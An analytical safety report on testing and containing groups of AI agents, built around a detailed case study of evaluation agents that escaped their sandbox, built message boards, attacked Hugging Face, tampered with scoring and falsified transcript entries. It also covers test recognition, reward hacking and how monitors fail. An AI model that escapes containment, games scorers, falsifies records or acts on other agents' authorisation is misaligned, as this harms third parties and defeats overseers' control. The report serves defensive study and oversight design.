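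The security firm Irregular tested agents in a setting closer to an ordinary workplace. It built a real network for a fictional company and gave agents routine jobs such as researching documents and maintaining backups. In some situations the agents engaged in offensive cyber behaviour. The finding is useful because the jobs were mundane, but this kind of experiment shows only that such behaviour is possible, without measuring how often it would occur.

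Even a group of 30 is tiny compared with the July attack on Hugging Face, which involved more than 1,000 agents, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Cost is probably one reason tests involve so few agents. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, so 3,000 runs of a single agent would cost about half a million dollars. If none failed, the testers could put the failure rate below 0.1%. The same money would buy only 100 runs with groups of 30, and if none of those failed, the testers could conclude only that fewer than 3% of groups fail. Testing agents one at a time therefore produces a more impressive figure for the same money, although that figure doesn't apply to groups.

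Enough time for testing is just as hard to get. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour review that Anthropic introduced before using a new model widely inside the company. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored use, and Anthropic acknowledged that long-running activity across a network was hard to test in a short period. Failures that build up in shared memory would be especially easy to miss in a day.

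A tester with a limited budget can compare 30 purchasing agents that share files as usual with 30 identical agents that can't reach one another. If unsafe orders appear mainly in the connected group, interaction between the agents is probably the cause. She should also start some of the runs from the agent whose files have the most readers.

### Why a test result is not a deployment rate

Astra completed an attack 29.2% of the time when its classifiers were off, earlier attempts had failed and an automatic reply told it to use its judgement. An ordinary customer's agent will rarely face all of these conditions.

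It is hard to estimate how much the safeguards would lower the 29.2% rate in deployment. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to trick it into giving prohibited cyber help, but those refusals are responses to a user's request, whereas in AISI's simulation the agent came up with the attack itself. Multiplying 29.2% by the remaining 8.5% to get a deployment rate of about 2.5% would ignore this difference. It would also assume that the safeguards work equally well in every run, when they may fail in the runs in which the agent is most persistent.

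The better method is to run the same tasks with the safeguards on, but this needs many more runs. If the safeguards stopped 99% of the attacks, about three would remain in every thousand runs, and a test of a hundred runs would probably find none. Even with enough runs, the result would be a rate for AISI's tasks, and customers will set different ones.

A test with the safeguards off can help an analyst estimate how often agents attempt a breach in the circumstances tested. To build a fault tree for the breach, the analyst still has to estimate how often those circumstances arise and how often the safeguards fail.

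### When a model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently, which AISI calls the main limitation of its Astra simulations. An isolated environment gives a model many clues that it is being tested. When AISI put an OpenClaw agent in a sandbox in April 2026, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it, despite AISI's precautions.

An agent that recognises a test can behave worse than it otherwise would, because it has less reason to avoid harming targets it believes are fake. The more common worry is that a model will behave well while it is being watched, a concern Transformer raises about Astra, which is unusually aware of evaluations.

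Suppose a model recognises the test in a share $a$ of runs and attacks in a share $b$ of those. If it attacks in a share $d$ of the runs it takes to be real, the tester observes

$$o = ab + (1-a)\,d$$

The tester knows $o$ but wants $d$. Since $b$ can be anything from 0 to 1, $d$ must lie between $(o-a)/(1-a)$ and $o/(1-a)$, with zero as the lower bound if the first value is negative. For the Astra result, $o$ is 0.292. If the model had recognised the simulation in 20% of runs, its rate in the others would be between 11.5% and 36.5%. If it had recognised the simulation in half of them, that rate could be between zero and 58%.

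Testers can narrow this range by estimating $a$, for example by looking for remarks about simulations in the model's written reasoning. The estimate may be too low, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. According to Transformer, Astra can also manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. A worst-case analyst should use the top of the range unless she has good evidence that the model rarely recognises the test.

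A related problem is that agents may cheat on capability tests. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If an agent looks up the answer, its score overstates its hacking skill. Wallace and colleagues blocked every website they could find that contained solutions to their exercises, and saw no agent use the browser to cheat.

### When the test itself causes harm

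Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems during evaluations. Anthropic describes four such incidents, all in tests built by the same partner. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The cyber safeguards were off, as is standard in such tests. The false assurance made things worse by giving Claude a reason to treat real systems as fake.

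Anthropic then searched its records for other cases. An automatic first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test of the search. A search with a 50% chance of missing each incident would still find all four about 6% of the time. Claude might also miss the same things as a reviewer that it missed as an agent.

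On the day AISI disclosed its incident, a second testing organisation reported more attempts by Anthropic and OpenAI models to compromise outside systems, some of them successful, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

### Conditions for a safe test

A test of dangerous abilities should start without internet access. AISI now requires testers to justify internet access each time. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the Zero Energy test still produced a clear result with the internet off. Testers can supply the software an agent needs in advance and replace outside websites with simulated ones.

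Testers then have to check that the isolation works. Anthropic's partner and the builders of Zero Energy both made configuration errors that gave agents more access than intended. Before each series of runs, someone should run a harmless program in the agent's environment to see whether it can reach outside systems. The program should also try to reach the other runs, to check that agents meant to be separate can't share accounts or files.

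The task needs a legitimate solution, and the instructions should state what is off limits. The Astra simulations showed that neither measure will stop every agent from overstepping. AISI therefore recommends assuming that a capable model may overstep, and limiting in advance what it could do.

Someone with the authority to stop the test also has to watch it while it runs. In July, AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring, and AISI is now adding monitors that can block an action as it happens. Testers should decide beforehand whom they would notify if something escaped the test environment.

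A model trained towards harm needs to be kept secure. Wallace and colleagues did not release their fine-tuned models and described the training only in general terms. Outside testers' access can also be a weak point. Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* describes a study in which the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, warns that state-sponsored hackers could exploit this access.

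By isolating the test, these precautions also make it less realistic and easier for the model to recognise. Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages, increasing exposure gradually as evidence accumulates. For a group of agents, testing could start in a closed simulation, then move to a few connected agents doing low-stakes work under supervision, and only then to more agents and longer runs. Testers should be very reluctant to add live targets at any stage, because the people affected may not have agreed to be part of an experiment, as was the case for the maintainer who rejected the malicious code in July.

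## The Hugging Face attack as a check on the method

The attack on Hugging Face is probably the best-documented case of many agents failing together, so analysts can use it to check whether their method would have found a real failure. Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August 2026. OpenAI's technical report covers events from the spring to late July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

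The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent gets a program with a known vulnerability and has to exploit it to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it broke in. OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers, and the agents had no direct access to the internet. They installed software through Artifactory, an internal service that stores software packages, and many of them used the same login.

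### From the first notes to the restart

The trouble started in training on 8 May, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't reach. It tried to break into Artifactory to get them, failed, and accidentally left a file there. Four days later another agent, missing a protein database, deliberately left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board. The agents didn't have to hack anything to build it, because their shared login already let them write to Artifactory.

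By 26 May, agents were using a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly with information from the board. Around that time, an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the board. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrative control of Artifactory, and a monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The staff who responded worked out that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way into the network. They advised that the run did not need to stop.

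The agents' heavy traffic brought Artifactory down late on 4 July. OpenAI investigated the next day, found that agents had administrative control, and took the service offline. It then removed the shared login, blocked the flaw and started a clean copy of Artifactory, which erased the old messages. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

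### The attack

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in the new round of tests, according to Wijk and colleagues. On 8 July some of them reached the internet through Artifactory again, and two new message boards appeared about five hours apart. The founder of the later board didn't know about the earlier one. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages on it.

The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so they could have passed immediately by submitting it. They didn't, because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer, the program that marks each attempt, would check their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained the wrong way. OpenAI was not running such a check, but the agents spent the next few days trying to fool it. One agent with a large computing budget handed out hundreds of assignments, including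 replacing the programs the agents were supposed to attack and tampering with the scoring.

On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face users' login details exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal internal information, including more credentials. By the afternoon, another agent could run its own commands on the servers. In less than 13 hours, agents went from controlling one part of the system to having administrative access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

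About 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran an unreleased research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect something outside the agents ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the break-in had affected its own data.

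On 19 July a monitoring tool detected agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, in an incident separate from the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating this incident, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of those credentials because an attacker had taken them. OpenAI therefore learned of its role a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

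### How the causes combined

Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that could do their tasks had little reason to look for help, and an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one (0.93 ÷ 198, compared with 0.07 ÷ 700).

The others kept looking because OpenAI had trained the research model to keep working on hard problems. It had also trained the model to collaborate with other agents. The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and join the board. Training had also rewarded some agents for doing things they were not allowed to do. In one exercise, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent gave itself administrative access, changed the time and received a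 reward.

Artifactory connected the stuck agents by making one agent's discovery available to all of them, so agents had reason to keep trying after they had run out of their own ideas. Without impossible tasks, persistence or the shared service, the attack would probably have been much smaller, though nobody has rerun the test to find out.

### Where the accounts differ

| | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
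|---|---|---|
| Why agents attacked Hugging Face | To find solutions to their tasks | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked |
| Hugging Face logins found on 10 July | 14 | 2 |
| Tasks that may be impossible | 22% have never been solved | 30–40%, according to ExploitGym's designers |
| Falsified records | No effect on the logs that graders or monitors see | False entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts |

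The disagreement about motives matters most. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified about 60% as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% as mainly interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. Nearly all had some interest in both, and the investigators didn't have time to check the classifications closely. But the agents could already calculate their flags, so they had little use for answers, which supports the investigators' account. OpenAI's explanation may fit the start of the search better, when agents were asking one another for material about their tasks.

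The agents' motive affects what would have prevented the attack. If they wanted answers, OpenAI could have removed their reason to attack by keeping the answers off Hugging Face. This would have changed little if they wanted to understand the scorer.

The figures for impossible tasks are also hard to reconcile. If at least 30% of tasks are impossible by the intended route but models have produced correct answers to 78%, either some of those answers came from an unintended route or the designers' estimate is too high. The accounts of falsified records may refer to different logs. Wijk and colleagues saw only small, obvious tests of falsification, aimed at the automatic scorer and not at people, but they can't rule out subtler cases.

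### Limits of the investigations

Soon after OpenAI disclosed its role, AI executives demanded a fuller account, as Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported, and Hugging Face's chief executive asked for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI's report is detailed and admits embarrassing mistakes, but the company was investigating itself and chose what to look at. Nobody outside the company has confirmed much of its account of May and June.

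Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI limited the scope to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read came from the last week of that period. The seven agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or how well OpenAI responded. They could not run the research model. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

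On their second visit, the investigators had roughly 285 transcripts, which covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then invited them back and gave them a much larger set. To check its coverage, they picked 100 messages at random and identified a likely author in the set for 99 of them. The agents in the set were therefore probably responsible for more than 95% of the activity on the board, but their transcripts had gaps, so the set captured only a little over 90% of it. The investigators discovered only on this third visit that agents had falsified entries, which was one of the report's main findings.

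The transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. It made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-sounding description, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators found no sign that it lied to them but say they might not have noticed if it had. Using a model to investigate an attack in which it is a suspect risks a common-cause failure, because a tendency to side with other agents could affect both the attack and the analysis.

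Critics say the investigation should not count as independent. OpenAI set its scope, could edit the result and decides whether the same people get access next time. The investigators took no payment, but they accepted about $400,000 of free computing for the analysis. They also acknowledge that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced their judgement when drafting and editing. The critics are right that OpenAI controlled which questions the investigators could ask. There is less reason to think it controlled the findings, because the investigators contradict OpenAI on the agents' motives and describe falsified records that OpenAI had little interest in publicising.

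### What the method would have found, in hindsight

Warning signs are easy to find after a disaster, because everyone knows which ones to look for. In June, Artifactory was one of many internal services, and an analyst would also have flagged others that never caused trouble. A fair test would give documents from before the attack to analysts who had never heard of it, and count their false alarms as well as their successes. The analysis below is only a judgement about what each step could reasonably have revealed.

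**Drawing the boundary** would probably have helped most. An analyst who lists everything that one agent can write and another can read should find Artifactory, but only by checking what the agents' login allows. Anyone who went by its purpose would have recorded it as a place to download software. OpenAI's design had no channels between separate test runs, whereas a board with 1,200 members has 1,200 × 1,199, or about 1.4 million, one-way channels.

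A list of losses for outsiders would have included "our agents break into another company." It might not have named Hugging Face, although there had already been a hint in May, when some of the agents used exposed logins to create repositories on its site.

**STPA** would have drawn attention to two decisions. The first was the advice on 27 June not to stop the run. In STPA's terms, stopping the run was a control action that was needed but not provided, because the responders knew about the board but did not treat it as grounds for stopping. The second was the restart on 7 July. OpenAI had repaired the flaw it knew about, but its leaders didn't understand that agents in separate runs were working together. The halt therefore ended too soon, much like the pharmacist's halt that ends before every pump has the corrected library.

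STPA might also have shown that it is unsafe to set an agent a task it can't do by legitimate means. The agents' false belief about the scorer would have been much harder to predict. An analyst could ask what happens if an agent misunderstands how it will be scored, but few would guess that hundreds of agents would attack another company as a result.

When **choosing scenarios** before May, an analyst could easily have discarded "700 supposedly isolated agents jointly attack Hugging Face" because it would have fallen below most plausibility floors. The broader family, "agents escape and harm a third party", would have been more likely to be kept. By the end of June, that family should have been near the top of the list because agents had already reached the internet and taken over an internal service.

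**Common-cause reasoning** would have exposed a weakness in the sandbox. OpenAI relied on one barrier between agents and another between agents and the internet. A route through Artifactory bypassed both, although they look like separate safeguards on a fault tree. Repairing one flaw left both barriers dependent on Artifactory, and agents used a different flaw within two days of the clean restart. The secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool, so a single intrusion could have threatened detection as well as containment.

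The attack also shows how misleading it can be to assume that runs are independent. If 1,200 agents had finished their tests without attacking anyone, a tester who assumed the runs were independent could have put the chance of an attack below 0.25% per run. Because the agents shared a board, the tester would have had only one observation.

Near misses were another reason to revise the probabilities. The company in the earlier fault-tree example expected its agents to escape and be caught about once in 280 years. OpenAI's agents gained forbidden internet access in May and took over Artifactory in June. Any fault tree with low probabilities for such events would have needed updating before the tests resumed.

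The method would probably have missed how far and how fast the attack spread. The purchasing company's analyst assumed that each agent would contact three to six others, but an agent that posts on a message board contacts every agent that reads it. After an agent showed on 11 July that it could extract files from Hugging Face, the share of active agents taking part rose from about 20% to more than 90% within hours.

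An analyst who used game theory and assumed that the agents cared only about their own scores would have underestimated their loyalty to each other. OpenAI scored each agent only on its own task, and most would never meet again, so a self-interested agent should have used other agents' discoveries and contributed nothing. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice agents doing this. Many volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances. One agent tried to delay such an experiment by two hours, until another argued that it had already spoiled its own score and that the results would help hundreds of others. The experiment then appears to have gone ahead. The research model's training in collaboration may explain this behaviour.

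No agent acted as a safeguard either. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and at least one refused to join. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it considered this social engineering. But in about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

### A rare confluence or a warning

OpenAI attributes the attack to a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents, but this is hard to reconcile with its own chronology. Impossible tasks were common, OpenAI had trained for persistence, and agents had been exchanging messages since May. Agents also formed a new message board soon after OpenAI erased the old one. The July agents had trained while the earlier board existed, so the two boards were not independent, but this connection makes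 a recurrence more likely. Wijk and colleagues add that improvised message boards have appeared in incidents with other companies' agents.

Large numbers of agents also make an unlikely combination probable. If a company runs 10,000 agents, 22% of them have an unsolved task, and one in 1,000 of these tries to contact others, the chance that at least one does is about 89%.

OpenAI's stronger argument is that the tests lacked the safeguards on its released products. In preliminary experiments, the software and standing instructions that customers' agents use made attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times less likely. But a hundredth of 700 agents is still seven, and a single agent found both the Hugging Face logins and the first way in. This calculation is crude, since seven agents would have had fewer discoveries to build on, but it suggests that a large reduction in each agent's tendency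 to attack might not be enough when thousands of agents run together.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, draws a much more alarming conclusion. Writing in a personal capacity, she calls the attack a major warning and possibly the last clear one. She thinks it was more than halfway from the reward hacking known six months earlier to AI agents taking over, starting with the company that built them. She expects agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company within about six months.

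Her "halfway" is hard to assess because nobody has a scale for the distance. The agents were also trying to get a passing score, not lasting power. Cotra accepts that they made little effort to hide from people, but she thinks they could easily have been secretive if their aim had been to fool human investigators instead of a scorer. This is plausible, since they had learned to falsify some of the records that investigators later read. It doesn't show that future agents will try to deceive people, but a worst-case analyst can't assume they will be as careless about human attention as these agents were.

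## Preventing, containing and stopping failures inside one organisation

An organisation that owns every agent in a system can change any of them, cut the connections between them or switch them all off without asking anyone else. Reid and colleagues call this unilateral reach. The owner can still easily choose the wrong measure, because each measure works against some kinds of failure and does little about others.

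| Kind of failure | Measures that act on it | What they leave untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Spread from agent to agent | Fewer contacts, separate groups, no shared files that every agent can edit | A flaw that all the agents share |
| Overload | Spare capacity, limits on retries | False information |
| A few faulty agents | Voting | An error that most of the voters make |
| A shared flaw | Different models, or a check that uses no model | Spread between agents |
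| Collusion | Rewards that make silence unprofitable | Honest mistakes |
| Training that rewards bad behaviour | Better tasks and scoring | Attacks from outside |
| Failures nobody foresaw | Monitoring, stopping and recovery | Harm done before the stop |

In the hospital's timing error, the rate worker and the checker both used a drug strength that was about to change. Ten checkers built on ten different models would also have approved the rate file, because all ten would have read the same outdated strength. Limiting messages between the agents wouldn't have helped either. The checker needs to wait until both workers have finished, review the two files together and compare the dose with a limit that no agent can edit.

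### Limiting spread

With six contacts per agent and a 25% chance that each accepts a false price list, the purchasing company's reproduction number $R$ was 1.5, so an outbreak could grow. If the company halves the contacts,

$$R = 3 \times 0.25 = 0.75$$

and outbreaks die out after reaching a mean of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 4 agents.

The company can shorten each agent's list of permitted recipients or limit how often it sends messages. Suppose a compromised agent sends one message an hour and somebody stops it after six hours. Limiting it to one message every two hours would reduce $R$ as much as stopping it after three hours.

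The margin is thin because, with three contacts, $R$ rises above 1 again if an attacker finds wording that more than a third of the agents accept. For the worst case, the analyst should assume that every agent accepts the message, so the only dependable limit is the number of agents the message can reach. If the company splits its forty agents into eight groups of five that share nothing, a false price list planted in one group can mislead at most five agents. Those five can spend at most 25,000 dollars in a day, compared with 200,000 for all forty.

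Agents are hard to isolate fully because shared folders connect them even when direct messages are limited. If all forty agents can read and edit the same folder, each has 39 contacts and $R$ is 39 × 0.25, or nearly 10. The company should therefore start by removing such folders or making them read-only.

Separating agents can also make other failures more likely. Suppose agents trust a price list when at least a quarter of the agents they consult are using it. One mistaken agent can then convince an agent with three contacts, but not one with six. Reducing contacts to stop contagion can therefore let this kind of error spread. The company can avoid this by limiting whom agents message while still letting them consult the supplier's original list.

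Small groups also have less spare capacity to share. If every agent can handle 20% more than its usual load, a pool of forty can lose six agents, which raises the load on the rest by 18%. A group of five can't lose any, because losing one would raise the load on the other four by 25%.

### Least privilege and separate logins

Least privilege means giving each agent only the access its task requires. The hospital's rate worker needs to read the reference table of safe doses, but not to edit it. Without permission to edit, it could not have changed the table to match its own mistake.

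Each agent also needs its own login. When agents share one, staff find it harder to tell which agent did what, and they can't revoke one agent's access without cutting off the others. Security specialists interviewed for IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) recommend treating agents like employees with privileged access and giving them short-lived credentials. OpenAI says its agents obtained access tokens valid for a year during the July attack. Tokens that expired after an hour would have forced the agents to keep finding a way back in, and each attempt could have been detected.

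Separate logins don't help if a service also accepts requests from agents that haven't logged in. Two days after OpenAI removed Artifactory's shared login, an agent started a new message board there without logging in, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

### Voting and Byzantine faults

Sometimes only a few of a system's agents are faulty. An agent has a Byzantine fault if it can do anything, including staying silent, lying or giving different answers to different agents. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease introduced the name in 1982, with a story about generals who must agree on a plan even though some of them are traitors.

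Suppose $n$ agents vote on whether to release a drug library, and up to $f$ of them are faulty. They can't wait for every vote, because faulty agents may never reply, so they have to decide after $n - f$ votes. But the missing votes may belong to sound agents whose messages are late. In that case all $f$ faulty agents have voted, and only $n - 2f$ of the votes are sound. The sound votes must outnumber the faulty ones:

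$$n - 2f > f \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge 3f + 1$$

Ten agents can therefore tolerate three arbitrary faults, because they decide after seven votes, at least four of which are sound. Nine agents can't, since they would have to decide after six votes, three of which might be false.

Waiting for seven votes also prevents the group from approving two conflicting libraries. Any two sets of seven agents out of ten share at least four members. At least one of these is sound, and a sound agent won't approve both libraries.

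One organisation may not need this much protection, which is meant for systems in which nobody trusts a central counter. If an ordinary program that no agent can change collects the votes and closes the poll at a deadline, a simple majority is enough. Ten agents can then tolerate four faults, provided the other six agents' votes arrive in time.

Both versions limit the number of faulty agents, regardless of why they are faulty. If ten voters run the same model and a flaw in it affects all of them, $f$ is 10, and the vote is unanimous and wrong. If each agent is wrong 1% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that more than three out of ten are wrong is about 1 in 500,000. If a shared cause is behind 10% of the errors, the chance rises to about 1 in 1,000, which is no better than for the hospital's three checkers.

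The hospital could survive the failure of any one model by using each model for at most three of the ten voters, which takes at least four models. But different companies' models often make the same mistakes. To survive any two models failing together, the hospital would have to make sure that no two models ran more than three voters between them. That takes nine models, and few organisations will find nine that are good enough.

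Extra models also add many queries for little or no gain in accuracy. Voting together raised the accuracy of the three leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested by at most about two percentage points, and it took three times as many queries. In the test on Colombian law, fifteen models needed fifteen times as many queries and still did worse than the best one alone.

In the Colombian test, the majority outvoted a correct answer on about 14% of the questions. An organisation can make better use of several models by asking a human when they disagree. This still misses errors that all the models share, so the hospital should also have a short program that multiplies rate by strength and blocks any dose above a fixed limit. The program has its own faults, but it won't misread an ambiguous label the way a language model might.

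Voters should not see one another's conclusions before they vote. Otherwise, a persuasive faulty agent could sway other voters and increase the number of faulty votes from three to ten. No voting rule can protect against a failure as widespread as the one in July, when nearly all the active agents joined the attack within hours.

### Removing causes in training

Besides using voting and separation, which don't try to change the agents' behaviour, the developer can change what training rewards. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing its code. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and earned the reward. OpenAI later found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that led to the July attack.

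A developer can start by removing impossible tasks, but it may not know which ones they are. Removing every ExploitGym task that no model had solved would also remove any that are possible but very hard, which are useful for measuring the most capable models. OpenAI admits that faults in its systems and the scale of its training make it difficult to ensure that every training task has a legitimate solution. Limiting how long agents work on unsolved tasks would let developers keep using those tasks for measurement while giving agents less time to probe the sandbox.

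Rewarding an agent for stopping also helps. Suppose an agent earns one point for a correct result and nothing for giving up. On an impossible task, a cheat that works 30% of the time earns 0.3 points on average, so training reinforces cheating. If the developer gives 0.4 points for stopping, the agent scores higher on average by stopping. But the same is then true on any solvable task where its chance of success is below 40%, which makes the agent less useful.

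Penalties avoid this problem. If graders catch half of all attempts to cheat and deduct a point each time, cheating earns

$$0.5 \times 0.3 - 0.5 \times 1 = -0.35$$

and the agent does better to stop even if stopping earns nothing. Honest attempts at hard tasks carry no penalty, so the agent has no reason to abandon them. The weakness is that training still rewards the cheating that graders miss. If they missed one kind entirely, it would again earn 0.3.

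OpenAI is combining the two approaches. Its graders assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it succeeded, and they reward agents for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

Agents also have to recognise who can give them more authority. During the July attack, one agent hesitated because running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. OpenAI is building training exercises that teach models to distrust such instructions. A company can also accept approvals only through a channel that agents can't write to, so that the safeguard doesn't depend on an agent's judgement.

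OpenAI believes that its models learned to improvise communication channels partly because it had rewarded them for using an official collaboration tool. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply, which a developer tracking only the overall rate would have missed.

### Watching the whole population

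In July, agents on the main message board each posted an average of about 58 messages and files over five days, or about a dozen a day. That rate would look unremarkable in most transcripts, so a limit on each agent's messages would probably have had little effect unless it was very strict.

The pattern is much clearer across the population than in single transcripts, where a reviewer sees only an occasional agent doing something slightly odd. Suppose that each of 1,200 agents normally has a 1% chance per day of writing to a service meant only for downloads. The company should expect about 12 such agents a day, with a standard deviation of 3.5 if they act independently. If the chance rises to 3%, there will be about 36, which is about seven standard deviations above normal.

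Agents that run the same model don't act independently, so a harmless software update could cause the same jump. The count is a good reason to investigate but does not prove that anything is wrong. Other useful measures are how many agents read the same unexpected file and how often separate runs use the same credential. Specialists at IANS also recommend comparing activity across runs, because repeated probing may look suspicious only when someone views the runs together.

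OpenAI told reporters that it had always monitored its agents closely, but only for the "highest risk workloads", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called closely watching agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring". His criticism is fair, especially because OpenAI was running a hacking test with its cyber safeguards off.

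### When to stop a run

A monitor that catches nearly everything will also raise many false alarms. Suppose a company has 10,000 runs a day, one of which is dangerous. A monitor that catches 99% of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones raises about 101 alarms a day, of which one is real.

Even so, stopping a single run may be worthwhile. If an hour's pause costs 500 dollars and prevents a breach that would cost 500 million, it pays for itself when the chance of a breach is above one in a million, and the chance that the alarm is real is far higher, at 1%. Pausing all 10,000 runs costs 5 million dollars an hour, which raises the break-even chance to 1%. If the company paused every run at every alarm, its agents would never finish their work.

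The company should therefore pause one run on weak evidence and the whole population on stronger evidence. Suppose a second reviewer confirms 95% of the real alarms and 2% of the false ones. About a third of the alarms it confirms are real, which easily justifies stopping the whole population. This assumes the two reviewers make independent errors. If both are language models, they may overlook the same things.

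Someone also needs the authority to stop the runs, and a default to follow when they are unsure. In June, OpenAI's staff let the test continue even though they knew about the message board. Under OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The events of 19 July suggest how much the rule could help. A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03. Agents read 956 stored secrets two hours and forty minutes later, and staff began stopping the tests only at 17:37. A pause 30 minutes after the alert would probably have prevented the agents from reading the secrets.

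Thirty minutes may still be too long. On 11 July, agents uploaded a malicious dataset to Hugging Face and, 29 minutes later, shared the credentials it exposed with the whole message board. For clear violations, such as reaching the internet from a closed sandbox, the stop should be automatic.

### Revoking access and restoring the system

Keys and accounts that agents leave behind can still give access after the agents are stopped. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material from the earlier attack in a part of Artifactory that anyone could read, and used it to regain administrative control. Recovery staff therefore have to replace every key the agents could have copied, delete any accounts they created and rebuild the affected machines from clean copies. Early on 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disabled 311 storage areas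 the agents had used for messages.

Staff also need a complete list of what is running. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down everything involving the family of research models behind the attack. It later found another version still in use and shut that down on 29 July.

The hospital recovers by restoring the last safe drug library. The pumps should keep a copy so that a nurse or pharmacist can switch back without relying on the agents. The hospital can also send each new library to 20 of its 2,000 pumps and wait a day before releasing it to the rest, so that an undetected error reaches 99% fewer pumps on the first night.

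Drills can test whether these measures work. The hospital could put a wrong library on test pumps without warning the staff on duty, then time how long they take to notice, decide, halt releases and restore the old library. Some drills should take place while the usual pharmacist is away. One success is weak evidence, and even 20 successes in 20 drills would show with 95% confidence only that the procedure fails less than 14% of the time, assuming the drills resemble a real emergency.

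### OpenAI's claims about what would have helped

OpenAI's August 2026 plan covered containment, monitoring, training and incident response. The company also reported retrospective tests of safeguards that had not been running during the attack.

| Safeguard | What OpenAI reports | Weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions | They would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach | OpenAI had improved them using records of the attack |
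| Automatic review of risky actions | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested | A flag helps only if it blocks the action or somebody responds |
| Classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity | They would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe | The test asked for exploits, so they would probably have flagged honest work too |

OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitors. They would have alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI did this reconstruction itself, and no independent validation has been published. The monitors may be less effective against an attack they weren't tuned on, and an early alert helps only if staff act on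 it.

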